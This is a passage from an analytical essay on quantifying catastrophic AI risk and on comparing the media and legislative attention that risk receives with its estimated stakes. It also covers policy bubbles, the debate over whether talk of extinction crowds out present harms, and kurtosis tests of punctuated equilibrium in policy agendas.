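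Superforecasters usually give lower odds of an AI disaster than experts do, but they gave higher odds of a smaller one. The median superforecaster gave a 70 per cent chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, against 62 per cent for the median expert and 35 per cent for the public. Superforecasters evidently think AI is dangerous but doubt that its accidents and attacks would grow to kill hundreds of millions. Some LEAP panellists explained such doubts by saying that smaller disasters would prompt governments to act first.

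### What a poor record on AI progress implies

Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) compares forecasts from the previous 18 months with what happened. Todd found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI researchers underestimated it by less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies passed that by July. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess was that AI would first solve a mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. Todd says AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

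The forecasting record is more mixed than Todd's title suggests. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* finds that the median forecasts in another set of predictions were mostly close. Forecasters expected AI to score 40 per cent on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2025, and it scored 40.7 per cent. Their forecast for a test of hacking skill was 20 points too low. Todd also notes that most forecasters were right to expect little effect on GDP and employment so far.

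Todd's findings remove one reason for preferring superforecasters to specialists, namely that superforecasters are better at prediction in general. The findings are also evidence that the rapid scenario is more likely than previously thought. In the example above, raising its chance from 25 to 50 per cent would raise the risk by 2100 from 4 to 6 per cent, even if estimates of how dangerous rapid progress is stayed the same.

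But a forecaster who is wrong about how fast AI improves can still be right about its consequences. A global catastrophe also requires that people deploy dangerous systems, that safeguards fail and that nobody stops the damage in time. Todd did not score forecasters' judgements about any of these. Company leaders' accuracy about capabilities is also not evidence for the 10 to 25 per cent risks that some of them have mentioned in interviews.

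### The economists' route

Economists can put a value on a risk by asking how much people would give up to avoid it. American government agencies value a life at about $10 million when they set safety rules, a figure that reflects what people will pay for small reductions in their chance of dying. It implies that avoiding a 1 per cent chance of death is worth $100,000 to an average American, which is more than a year's GDP per person.

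The economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, builds a model on this figure. A typical person divides their income between consumption and reducing the risk from AI. At the end of a period of, say, ten years, humanity either goes extinct or survives for good. More spending lowers the chance of extinction but leaves less to consume in the meantime. The best choice is the point where another dollar of consumption is worth exactly as much as the extra safety it could buy, which gives

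s ÷ (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Here s is the share of GDP to spend each year. Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 per cent. The value of life is in years of consumption, so at $56,000 a year, $10 million is about 180 years. With a deliberately low effectiveness of 0.01 and a risk of 1 per cent, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 0.018, so the person should spend about 1.8 per cent of GDP.

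That is a rough lower bound, since effectiveness and risk both depend on how much people spend. For the full solution, Jones assumes that no spending can remove part of the risk and that the rest shrinks exponentially as spending grows. The baseline result is to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for ten years, which would cut the risk from 1 per cent to 0.67 per cent. The table changes one input at a time.

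| Input | Baseline | Alternative | Best annual spending under the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction risk without spending | 1% | 0.5% | 8.3% of GDP |
| Share of the risk that spending could remove | 50% | 20% | 5.9% |
| Part of that share removed by spending one year's GDP | 50% | 20% | 7.2% |
| Value of a life | $10 million | $5 million | 8.3% |
| Years until the risk arrives | 10 | 20 | 10.2% |
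| Value placed on future generations | None | One generation the size of today's | 29.5% |

Jones also ran the model 10 million times with random inputs, including risks from zero to 2 per cent. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP, and it was at least 1 per cent in 65 per cent of the runs. In 33 per cent, the best choice was to spend nothing, because the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it. For comparison, Jones notes that the United States lost nearly 4 per cent of GDP by curtailing activity during the Covid-19 pandemic, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3 per cent, though nobody knows whether that was the right amount.

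The result is very sensitive to timing. With the other inputs at their baseline, Jones's equations imply that spending is worthwhile only if the risk over the decade exceeds about 0.24 per cent. A 1 per cent chance of extinction justifies spending 15.8 per cent of GDP if the danger is near, but no spending if it is spread evenly over 75 years, because the risk is then only 0.13 per cent per decade. This threshold is probably too high, because the model leaves out any reduction in later decades' risk that the spending would also bring.

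Jones reaches these figures without counting future generations. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, likewise argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports much more spending on preventing catastrophes. They see relying on ordinary cost-benefit analysis as an advantage, because a policy based on the value of all future people would require extreme sacrifices from the present generation, and no democratic government could adopt it. But both arguments depend on how likely a catastrophe is, and Jones takes the range of risks from expert opinion.

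### Present harms in the same units

The value of a life also makes it possible to compare deaths with financial losses. The US Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) received reports of nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses in 2025, up from $10.3 billion in 2022. At $10 million a life, the 2025 losses are equivalent to about 2,100 deaths. A fair comparison with extinction risk should count only American lives. For a US population of about 340 million, a 0.01 per cent chance of extinction over 75 years amounts to expected losses of roughly $4.5 billion a year, and a 1 per cent chance to $450 billion. Reported cybercrime losses are therefore larger than the expected losses from extinction on the lowest risk estimate, but much smaller on the middle one.

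The $21 billion overstates AI's part because much cybercrime doesn't involve AI, but it also leaves out unreported losses. The LEAP forecasts come a little closer to isolating AI's effect. The median expert expects reported losses of $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. The $24 billion difference is the extra loss expected from faster progress, and it excludes losses AI would cause even if progress were slow.

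Few other present harms have even this much data. Deaths caused by AI are too rare to establish a trend, as the blogger titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*. Any trend would also describe current systems rather than the future ones people fear. The harm from a biased hiring system or a loss of privacy has no obvious monetary value.

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) compared different harms by having experts rate them on one scale. In late 2025 they surveyed 272 experts in three rounds, showing them one another's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. The experts rated 24 risks, each judging those they knew about, and estimated the chance of catastrophic harm within five years. Without new safeguards, the average estimate was at least 10 per cent for 18 of the 24 risks. It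 was 21.5 per cent for dangerous AI capabilities, 21.0 per cent for weapons and cyberattacks, and 12.8 per cent for false information. With practical, cost-effective safeguards, the estimates for the first two fell to 12 per cent each.

These percentages are far higher than the tournament's because the threshold is far lower. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. At $10 million a life, a million deaths are equivalent to a loss of $10 trillion, a hundred times the financial threshold. An analyst can't convert the 21.5 per cent into expected deaths without knowing which of these outcomes the experts had in mind, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that different experts may have pictured different ones. An analyst also can't add up the 24 probabilities, because a single disaster could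 count under several headings.

### Whether the probabilities are usable

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject this approach in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They accept that evidence of an existential risk may arrive too late to be useful, but point out that governments have to set priorities and give little attention to some possible threats, such as an alien invasion. Astronomers can calculate the chance of an asteroid strike from physics and past impacts, but AI has no comparable past cases, and the outcome depends on what people decide to do. They think putting a number on such a guess makes speculation look like measurement. They prefer policies that make sense across a wide range of risk estimates.

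Part of their case is hard to dispute, because we will not know which estimates were right until it is too late. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that the superforecasters are right to put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.01 per cent and that the experts are right to put it at 0.35 per cent. If 2030 passes without a catastrophe, the probability they give to the superforecasters' estimate should rise only from 50 per cent to 50.1. The numbers may also not be meant literally. Axios notes in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* that inside an AI company, a 10 per cent risk can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. Anthropic's Evan Hubinger has given a figure close to that for the next decade.

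Molly Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, replied that probabilities are useful even for rare and unprecedented events. Hickman works for Metaculus, whose business is forecasting, but her argument doesn't depend on that. Stated probabilities let people see who has predicted AI progress well, and they can be used alongside scenarios and other kinds of planning. Judging predictions this way works better for capabilities, which forecasters can check within a year or two, than for extinction. Narayanan may agree about capabilities, since he co-wrote the LEAP paper, which promises precise and falsifiable forecasts.

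A stronger reply is that unreliable estimates can't show that the risk is negligible any more than they can show that it is 10 per cent, and governments still have to decide what to spend. In Jones's baseline, spending nothing is right only if the risk over the next decade is below about a quarter of one per cent. A government that spends nothing is therefore assuming, whether or not it has said so, that the risk is low or that spending wouldn't help.

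In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) takes a position between the two, accepting that expert guesses may be the best evidence available but also recommending ways of handling uncertainty that don't reduce it to one probability. One of these, testing the conclusion at both ends of the range, suits a comparison of attention with stakes. Expected deaths are a thousand times higher at 10 per cent than at 0.01 per cent, and the representation ratio will vary widely with them. A claim that a parliament neglects catastrophic AI risk is much stronger if it holds at 0.01 per cent than if it holds only at 10 per cent.

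## Comparing attention with stakes

Since the 1970s, researchers have compared newspaper coverage of different causes of death with the number of people who die from each. Their studies are the best model for comparing attention to AI risk with its stakes. Official statistics provide the death counts, so researchers only have to measure the coverage.

### News coverage of causes of death

Combs and Slovic (1979) counted articles about 41 causes of death in two local newspapers, one in Eugene, Oregon, and one in New Bedford, Massachusetts, in alternate months over a year. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) reprints the figures. The table combines the two newspapers' counts for four broad categories.

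| Cause | US deaths per year | Articles | Share of deaths | Share of articles | Ratio of the shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disease | 1,740,450 | 182 | 91.8% | 13.8% | 0.15 |
| Accidents | 112,750 | 551 | 5.9% | 41.8% | 7.0 |
| Suicide | 24,600 | 56 | 1.3% | 4.3% | 3.3 |
| Homicide | 18,860 | 528 | 1.0% | 40.1% | 40 |

The last column is the representation ratio, which compares two shares within a stated set of risks:

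representation ratio = share of attention ÷ share of the stakes

A ratio of 1 means the shares match. Homicide got 40 times its proportionate share of coverage, and disease got about a seventh of its share. The two newspapers' article counts had a correlation of 0.98, so the choice of newspaper mattered little. Homicide articles also tended to be more than twice as long as the others, so counting words would have given homicide an even higher ratio.

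Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025) repeats the exercise for 15 causes that accounted for 76 per cent of American deaths in 2023. It uses Media Cloud to count articles in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and Fox News. Heart disease and cancer caused 56 per cent of the deaths and got 7 per cent of the coverage. Homicide had a ratio of 43 in the *New York Times*, close to the 1970s figure, although the sets of causes differ. Terrorism had a ratio of over 18,000.

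The terrorism ratio is much less reliable than the homicide ratio. Only 16 people died from terrorism in the United States in 2023. If 160 had died and the coverage had stayed the same, the ratio would have been about 1,800. An earlier analysis (Ritchie, 2019) put the terrorism ratio at almost 4,000 and the homicide ratio at 31, so the ratio for the rarer cause changed far more between samples. The 2023 coverage figure also includes articles about terrorism in conflicts, while the death figure includes only deaths in the United States (Acisu, 2025). That must have raised the ratio considerably in the year of the Hamas attack on Israel.

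Coverage doesn't follow changes in deaths over time either. For *Death in the news*, Calvin Isch collected monthly deaths from 14 risks between 1999 and 2020, along with news articles numbering 823,406, according to Gardiner and Allan's *How News Coverage Distorts America's Leading Causes of Death*. Changes in the number of deaths explained only about 2 per cent of the changes in coverage. Heart disease got one article for every 323 deaths, and terrorism got 36 articles for every death.

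In *Actual Causes of Death in Relation to Media, Policy, and Funding Attention*, Pilar, Eyler and colleagues (2020) extended the comparison to Congress. They ranked ten underlying causes, such as tobacco, poor diet and firearms, by deaths and by several kinds of attention from 2010 to 2019. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that deadlier causes always got more attention. The correlation was 0.27 for bills proposed, 0.19 for laws passed and 0.16 for federal research funding. With only ten causes, none of these correlations is statistically distinguishable from zero. Keyword searches matched 398 bills a year for tobacco, which killed about 440,000 Americans annually, and 428 for firearms, which killed 40,000. These counts include bills that barely touch on the subject. The search for physical inactivity matched 50 new laws a year, which is almost certainly more than Congress passed about exercise.

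Combs and Slovic also found that the public made the same mistakes as the newspapers. People's estimates of how many die from each cause correlated with the deaths reported in the press at 0.85 and 0.89, after adjusting for the true numbers. Slovic and colleagues point out that coverage may shape opinion, or the reverse. This complicates measurement for AI risk, because the probabilities used to estimate the stakes come from people who read the news. Heavy coverage could raise the estimated stakes along with the attention, bringing the ratio closer to 1 even if no one had learned more about the danger.

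### A worked example for AI risk

No published count seems to cover catastrophic AI risk and a varied set of other risks in the same record. The closest is in *Existential Risks to Humanity Should Concern International Policymakers* (Boyd and Wilson, 2020), which searched the United Nations' digital library and found 97 mentions of existential risks, 67 of them about nuclear war. The other 30 are too few to divide among the remaining risks.

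The example below therefore uses invented attention counts for an American newspaper that published 1,000 articles in a year on five risks. The stakes are expected American deaths per year:

- **Road accidents:** 30,000, the figure that Pilar and colleagues give for 2017.
- **Terrorism:** 16, the number of deaths in 2023.
- **Pandemics:** 20,000, assuming a pandemic that kills a million Americans every 50 years.
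- **Nuclear war:** 20,000, assuming a 5 per cent chance over 75 years of a war that kills 30 million Americans.
- **Catastrophic AI risk:** about 450, 45,000 or 450,000, for a 0.01, 1 or 10 per cent chance over 75 years that AI kills all 340 million Americans.

| Risk | Articles (invented) | Ratio if AI risk is 0.01% | Ratio if AI risk is 1% | Ratio if AI risk is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemics | 300 | 1.1 | 1.7 | 7.9 |
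| Road accidents | 250 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 4.4 |
| Terrorism | 250 | 1,100 | 1,800 | 8,200 |
| Nuclear war | 150 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 3.9 |
| Catastrophic AI risk | 50 | 7.8 | 0.13 | 0.06 |

With the same 50 articles, AI's share of attention is nearly eight times its share of the stakes at the lowest probability and about a seventeenth of it at the highest. The other ratios also change, because AI makes up most of the total stakes at the highest probability. Road accidents go from under-represented to heavily over-represented, although the number of deaths and the amount of coverage stay the same.

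Raising the assumed probability from 0.01 per cent to 10 per cent increases AI's expected deaths a thousandfold, but changes the ratio between its share of attention and its share of the stakes only about 135-fold. This is because AI is included in the total stakes, so its share can't exceed 100 per cent. Comparing AI with a single other risk removes this limit. Per expected death, AI gets 13 times as much coverage as road accidents at a probability of 0.01 per cent and one seventy-fifth as much at 10 per cent, a roughly thousandfold difference.

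The counting method matters much less. At 1 per cent, the ratio would be 0.07 if a stricter codebook halved the number of AI articles to 25, and 0.24 if a looser one doubled it to 100. Published checks on news coverage of causes of death suggest that errors of this size are realistic. When Acisu stopped counting articles with only one mention, the number of articles often fell by half or more, but the shares stayed roughly the same. Counting over 200 American news sources instead of three also gave similar shares. Pilar and colleagues found less agreement between two databases. Motor vehicles had 5.8 times as many mentions as tobacco in Media Cloud but 3.0 times as many in Nexis Uni, a newspaper archive.

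The definition of AI risk probably affects the count more than the choice of database does. In the company reports Jaworski and Sutton studied, moving from the loosest definition to the strictest cut the share roughly tenfold. The uncertainty about the probability of catastrophe is much larger still. Once the count is accurate to within a factor of two, more careful coding will do little to settle whether a newspaper neglects catastrophic AI risk, though it is still essential for measuring change over time.

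### Whether an under-represented risk deserves more attention

Boyd and Wilson inferred "inadequate attention" to risks other than nuclear war from how rarely the UN mentioned them, according to their abstract, reprinted in *Recent publications July 2020* (2020), a list from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). They may be right, but neither a count of mentions nor a representation ratio can establish it, because a legislature should spend its next hour on the risk where that hour would prevent the most harm, which isn't necessarily the largest risk.

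If doubling the attention to a risk always removes the same percentage of it, each extra hour achieves less than the one before, so giving all the time to the largest risk would be a mistake. The best division then gives each risk time in proportion to its stakes multiplied by its responsiveness (the percentage that a doubling would remove). A representation ratio of 1 for every risk is therefore ideal only if all the risks are equally responsive. If a doubling removed 2 per cent of road deaths but only 0.5 per cent of AI risk, the ideal ratio for AI would be a quarter of the ideal ratio for road deaths. Nobody has measured how responsive catastrophic AI risk is to legislators' attention, and its responsiveness may depend on whether there is a workable bill to discuss.

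Existing efforts to reduce a risk complicate the comparison because they lower its stakes. In the data of Pilar and colleagues, risks from sexual behaviour, including HIV, caused the fewest deaths of the ten causes and had the fewest mentions in Nexis Uni, but received the most federal research funding, at $5.4 billion a year. Deaths had fallen from about 30,000 in 1990 to 14,000 in 2017, probably in part because of such research. The funding therefore looks excessive compared with the deaths, even though the low number of deaths may be evidence that it worked. Similarly, the 16 deaths from terrorism occurred in a country that spends heavily on preventing it.

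Some LEAP panellists gave low estimates of AI risk because they expected governments to act. If a government ignored the risk because of those estimates, one of the reasons for them would no longer hold.

Much of the work on a risk also doesn't appear in legislative or media records, because policy subsystems seldom need a floor debate and military planning for nuclear war is largely secret. A low ratio of attention to stakes is more worrying if no specialists are working on the issue than if hundreds are. An analyst should therefore check budgets and staff numbers before calling a risk neglected.

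The content of coverage also matters. Isch labelled the remedies mentioned in 1,540 articles and found that articles on sensational risks such as homicide often discussed policy, while those on chronic diseases emphasised what individuals could do. A hundred articles about diet probably put less pressure on a legislature than a hundred about gun laws. Our World in Data doesn't want coverage to match deaths exactly, and notes that a newspaper constantly covering kidney failure would soon go out of business. The news is also supposed to report what is new, which is a reasonable defence of giving a fast-changing technology more attention per expected death than road accidents, whose toll readers can already guess.

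### Overreaction and underreaction

Attention can lead to bad policy. Slovic and colleagues warn that discussing an unlikely hazard can make it easier to imagine and so seem more likely, regardless of the evidence. Their example is recombinant DNA, the technique of combining genes from different organisms. Leading researchers publicly raised the remote risk that newly created organisms would escape, and at first they won praise. But the most frightening scenarios got the most publicity, many people forgot that the dangers were hypothetical, and the scientists were eventually vilified.

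Judging risks by what comes easily to mind can also produce complacency. People on flood plains tended to treat the worst flood they remembered as the worst possible, and purchases of earthquake insurance rose sharply after an earthquake, then declined as memories faded. People have no AI catastrophe to remember, but there are many films about one, so it is hard to predict whether the public will underestimate or overestimate the risk.

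Political scientists call an overreaction that lasts a policy bubble. Jones, Thomas and Wolfe (2014), in *Policy Bubbles*, compare it with a bubble in an economic market and examine three likely American cases: crime policy, school reform through charter schools and vouchers, and the privatisation of public services. Maor (2020), in *A social network perspective on the interaction between policy bubbles*, sets out the main definitions:

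- **Overinvestment:** a government invests in one policy instrument beyond its value for achieving the goal.
- **Overreaction:** a policy imposes real or perceived social costs without benefits that offset them.
- **Policy bubble:** overinvestment or overreaction that positive feedback and contagion sustain for a long time.
- **Negative policy bubble:** a sustained underreaction.

Positive feedback means that support for a policy generates more support. Maor's *Policy Bubbles* (2014) explains this by herding, in which people follow one another's judgement instead of the evidence. The surge of attention to crime in the late 1960s, and the federal spending that followed, show how a bubble could begin. Such spending becomes a bubble if it keeps growing whatever happens to crime.

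Maor also suggests that one policy bubble can contribute to another. A shared fear of immigrants in the United States in the 1990s and 2000s may have sustained harsh crime policy and record deportations while leading states with growing Latino populations to spend too little on education. This is plausible, but the evidence for policy bubbles is thin. Maor acknowledged in 2020 that no study had systematically identified them or found a reliable way to measure them. A later paper, *Towards a theory of policy bubbles*, still describes its contribution as groundwork for a potential theory.

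Even the definition of overreaction is hard to apply to AI, because calling a policy an overreaction requires an estimate of its benefits, which depends on the disputed probability. In Charles Jones's baseline, spending 1 per cent of GDP on reducing AI risk would be far too little if the chance of extinction over ten years is 1 per cent, and wasted if it is 0.1 per cent. Overinvestment is easier to identify because it concerns a single policy instrument. A government could set up an expensive licensing scheme that covers harmless chatbots and misses the most dangerous systems. It would then be overinvesting in licensing while underreacting to the risk as a whole, and a high count of speeches and laws would make the underreaction hard to see.

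### Whether extinction crowds out present harms

Many critics believe that catastrophic AI risk already gets too much attention, at the expense of current harms. *Big bang, low bar*, which disagrees with them, quotes a 2023 *Nature* editorial that called narratives about existential risk fearmongering and unconstructive. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that a House of Lords committee considered fears for human existence exaggerated and warned that they must not distract policymakers.

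Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, written for the non-profit AlgorithmWatch, accuses AI executives of drawing attention to enormous future harms to make present ones look small and to suggest that only their companies can control what they create. Tobacco companies, by contrast, fought regulation by asking for more evidence of harm. As evidence, Kayser-Bril points out that US government documents from 2016 and European Commission documents from 2021 did not list societal collapse among the risks of AI. But in a September 2023 speech, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen repeated the industry's language about extinction and praised voluntary rules for AI companies. According to Kayser-Bril, she pushed to weaken the EU's AI Act a few months later.

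This sequence shows that the official vocabulary changed, but it does not show that the change weakened the law. ChatGPT was released between the earlier documents and the speech, and its release could have caused both the worry about extinction and the wish to keep European companies competitive. The executives' motives also have no bearing on the size of the risk. Kayser-Bril's best evidence that they were insincere is that those who signed the call for a moratorium in March 2023 did not observe one themselves. But each may have been unwilling to stop alone, which is a common reason for requesting a rule that applies to everyone.

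*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the distraction argument into steps. Critics say that talk of extinction has effects, such as more hype and investment, that distract from present harms. For each effect, the paper examines whether it occurs, whether talk of extinction causes it and whether it would distract from present harms. It finds the causal step weak for hype, since ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the investment. One counterexample to the general claim is the US executive order on AI of October 2023, which came five months after industry leaders signed a statement on extinction and dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as catastrophic risks.

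Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim on individuals. In three online experiments in 2024, 10,800 American and British participants saw either no headlines or five headlines with short introductions. The five were all about existential risks, all about immediate risks or all about AI's benefits. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they differed only in content. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes and, in the later experiments, how likely and how serious each outcome was.

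The existential headlines raised participants' ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Ratings of immediate harms stayed the same or rose slightly, except that in the second experiment, participants who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This difference fell just short of significance after correction for the number of tests (p = 0.051). In the larger third experiment, the rating was 0.11 points higher, which was also not significant. Every group in that experiment thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

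The results are good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make people care much less about bias or job losses, at least straight away. They are weaker evidence about attention. Participants could rate every risk highly, but a committee that spends its only hearing of the month on loss of control can't also spend it on discrimination. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise notes that the finding leaves open what happens to institutional agendas, funding and expertise. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes too far in treating the experiments as settling the matter.

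A test for crowding out in a legislature would have to measure present harms as a share of all business. Suppose a parliament spends 20 hours on present AI harms and 2 on catastrophic risk in one year, then 25 and 10 in the next, and its total hours for all business stay the same. Present harms gain five hours, so the extra time for catastrophic risk comes from other subjects. A critic could still describe this as crowding out, because present harms fall from 91 to 71 per cent of the time spent on AI risk. The critic would have a much better case if the second year's figures were 14 and 8, though the decline in hours for present harms could still have other causes.

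### Reporting a comparison

Since people will go on disagreeing about the probability, the most useful figure to report is the one at which the verdict flips, where the representation ratio is exactly 1. At that point, AI's attention relative to all the other risks in the set equals its stakes relative to theirs, which gives

flip probability = (AI articles ÷ other articles) × yearly deaths from the other risks × years ÷ deaths if it happens

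In the example, the flip point is (50 ÷ 950) × 70,016 × 75 ÷ 340 million, or about 0.08 per cent over 75 years. If the risk is higher than that, catastrophic AI risk is under-represented in the invented newspaper. The table shows how the flip point depends on the count and on the risks in the set.

| Version of the example | Flip probability over 75 years |
|---|---|
| As above | 0.08% |
| Half as many AI articles | 0.04% |
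| Twice as many AI articles | 0.16% |
| Terrorism left out | 0.11% |
| Heart disease added (680,000 deaths, 60 articles) | 0.8% |

Adding heart disease raises the flip point tenfold because it kills so many people and gets so little coverage. An analyst could therefore make attention to AI look excessive by including heart disease, or insufficient by leaving it out. It is safer to use a set of threats that someone else chose for another purpose. RAND (2024), an assessment for the US government, covers six: AI, asteroid and comet impacts, sudden and severe climate change, nuclear war, severe pandemics and supervolcanoes. All six could cause a global catastrophe, so comparing them avoids the question of how a newspaper should weigh rare disasters against common diseases. However, some get so few mentions that a stable count may require several years of records.

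The ratio should appear as a range. With between 25 and 100 AI articles and a probability between 0.01 and 10 per cent, it runs from 0.03 to 15, which is too wide to support any headline conclusion. The flip point is more informative. Catastrophic AI risk would be under-represented in every row of the table at the AI researchers' median of 5 per cent, and over-represented in every row if the risk is below 0.01 per cent, as Yann LeCun believes. At 0.12 per cent, the probability of existential catastrophe given by the sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's study, the result would depend on how the analyst counted the articles and chose the other risks.

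## Testing for sudden jumps and for decline

Under Baumgartner and Jones's theory of punctuated equilibrium, a series of attention counts should show many tiny changes and a few enormous ones. Counts that follow Downs's issue-attention cycle should rise to a peak and then fall to a level above where they started. Researchers have tested punctuated equilibrium on hundreds of thousands of records, but have mostly tested Downs's cycle on one issue at a time.

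### Pooling changes across issues

A test for abrupt change needs counts for many issues over many years. These usually come from the Policy Agendas Project, which began in the United States in the early 1990s (Dowding, Hindmoor and Martin 2015, *The Comparative Policy Agendas Project*). Its coders sort hearings, laws and news stories into 19 major topics, such as health. Jones, Sulkin and Larsen (2003), in *Policy Punctuations in American Political Institutions*, calculated how much each topic's count changed from one year to the next, then put all the changes into one histogram. Fifty years of data on 19 topics give 931 changes.

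A change in attention can be measured in the number of hearings on a topic or in the topic's share of all hearings. If Congress holds 24 hearings on health one year and 12 the next, the count has fallen by 50 per cent. If health goes from 10 to 12 per cent of all hearings, its share has risen by 20 per cent. Shares are better for studying attention, because counts also rise when the whole agenda grows.

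The next step is to compare the histogram with a normal distribution, or bell curve. By the central limit theorem, the sum of many small, independent influences tends to be normally distributed. If a legislature adjusted its attention in proportion to thousands of unrelated developments, the changes in its attention should look roughly normal. An older account of budgeting, which Jones and Baumgartner (2005) call the incremental model, also implies moderate changes, since each agency starts from last year's budget and gets a fair share of any increase.

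American pensions policy followed a different pattern. After Congress amended the Social Security programme in 1939, two presidents urged further reform, committees held hearings, and members introduced 54 bills in 1941 alone, but Congress passed only two very minor adjustments in a decade. Then a single law in 1950 raised benefits by 77 per cent, and spending on the programme grew by 25 per cent in one year and 37 per cent in the next.

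*Punctuated Equilibrium in Comparative Perspective* (Baumgartner, Breunig and colleagues, 2009) compares this pattern to an earthquake. Friction holds two plates together while pressure builds, until they slip. The slip is violent because of the accumulated pressure, not because the pressure suddenly increased. Institutional friction is the difficulty that rules and procedures add to acting, such as the need for two chambers and a president to agree. While a problem seems tolerable, the institution does almost nothing about it. Once the pressure is strong enough to overcome the friction, the institution makes the changes it had put off. We would therefore expect many tiny changes, a few huge ones and hardly any in between.

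### Kurtosis and L-kurtosis

Kurtosis measures how far a distribution departs from the bell curve in this way:

kurtosis = average of (change − mean)⁴ ÷ [average of (change − mean)²]²

Kurtosis is 3 for any normal distribution, however wide. Its formula raises each change's distance from the mean to the fourth power, which gives large changes far more weight than small ones. If 100 yearly changes consist of 49 rises of 1 per cent, 49 falls of 1 per cent, one rise of 20 per cent and one fall of 20 per cent, the kurtosis is almost 40, compared with 1 if the two large changes are left out.

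Because a few freak values can dominate kurtosis, many researchers prefer L-kurtosis, which uses distances instead of fourth powers. Imagine drawing four changes at random, again and again, and putting each set in order of size:

L-kurtosis = average of [(largest − smallest) − 3 × gap between the middle two] ÷ (2 × average gap between two random changes)

L-kurtosis is 0 if the changes are spread evenly over a range, about 0.123 if they are normally distributed, and never more than 1. Kurtosis and L-kurtosis can give very different impressions of the same data. Bills introduced in the US Senate have a kurtosis of 66, which looks extreme, but an L-kurtosis of only 0.23.

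### Whether costlier actions come in larger jumps

Jones and colleagues ranked American institutions by how hard it is to act through them, from news coverage (the easiest) through hearings and laws to budgets (the hardest). Budgets rank hardest because they face the same obstacles as laws and also follow entrenched routines. The table gives Jones and colleagues' kurtosis figures, along with the L-kurtosis that Baumgartner and colleagues later calculated from similar data, mostly covering the 1940s to about 2000.

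| Yearly changes in | Kurtosis | L-kurtosis |
|---|---|---|
| Normal distribution, for comparison | 3 | 0.123 |
| *New York Times* stories | 10.2 | 0.28 |
| Senate hearings | 28.4 | 0.27 |
| House hearings | 29.3 | 0.33 |
| Laws | 23.8 | 0.25 |
| Budgets approved by Congress | 85.3 | 0.48 |

Every series changes much more abruptly than a normal distribution would predict, and budgets change the most abruptly by far. In the 2003 study, kurtosis averaged 6.4 for elections, the stock market and news; 22.8 for hearings, laws and other steps in policymaking; and 72.4 for budgets. This pattern is the main evidence that jumps grow more extreme as action gets harder.

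The evidence for the steps before budgets is weaker. Laws are harder to pass than hearings are to hold, yet they have a lower score on both measures. On L-kurtosis, which Baumgartner and colleagues consider the more accurate measure, they also score below news. Averaging the published figures for each stage gives a similar picture:

| Average L-kurtosis | United States | Denmark | Belgium |
|---|---|---|---|
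| Elections, news and protests | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Debates, bills, laws and similar steps | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| Budgets | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.64 |

(The Danish average for elections and news assumes that the figure of .025 printed for radio news is a misprint for 0.25.)

Changes become more abrupt at each stage in Denmark and Belgium, but only at the last stage in the United States. The Belgian series cover just ten yearly changes per topic. The safest conclusion is that spending changes in much larger jumps than talk does, while hearings may change no more abruptly than news coverage.

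Jones and colleagues got the order they expected when they used another method. They fitted a curve to the large increases in each series and measured how quickly it tapered off. News tapered off fastest, followed by hearings, executive orders and laws. But this measure also depends on how variable a series is overall, and small counts vary more by chance. The data contain about 18 laws per topic a year, compared with 37 newspaper stories, so friction may not explain all of the difference.

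*A general empirical law of public budgets* reports the same pattern in the budgets of many Western democracies, both presidential and parliamentary. Beaulieu-Guay and Costa found that changes in Canadian federal regulation from 1998 to 2019 also largely fitted Baumgartner and Jones's theory.

### What a few huge changes leave unexplained

Large jumps can come from friction or from people copying one another, as in a fad or a market bubble, and Jones and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't separate the two. Friction is a particularly weak explanation for news, because editors can change topics easily, yet shifts in coverage are still far more abrupt than a normal distribution would predict. Copying between newsrooms is a plausible reason.

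The comparison with a bell curve also assumes that the events institutions respond to are normally distributed. *Punctuated equilibrium or incrementalism in policymaking* (2019) shows that this requires their variability to stay constant over time, and gives an example from a major opinion survey in which it did not. Suppose changes are normally distributed every year, but half the years are turbulent, with a standard deviation three times as large as in calm years. The pooled kurtosis is then 4.9, so a legislature that responded in exact proportion to events would appear to be subject to friction.

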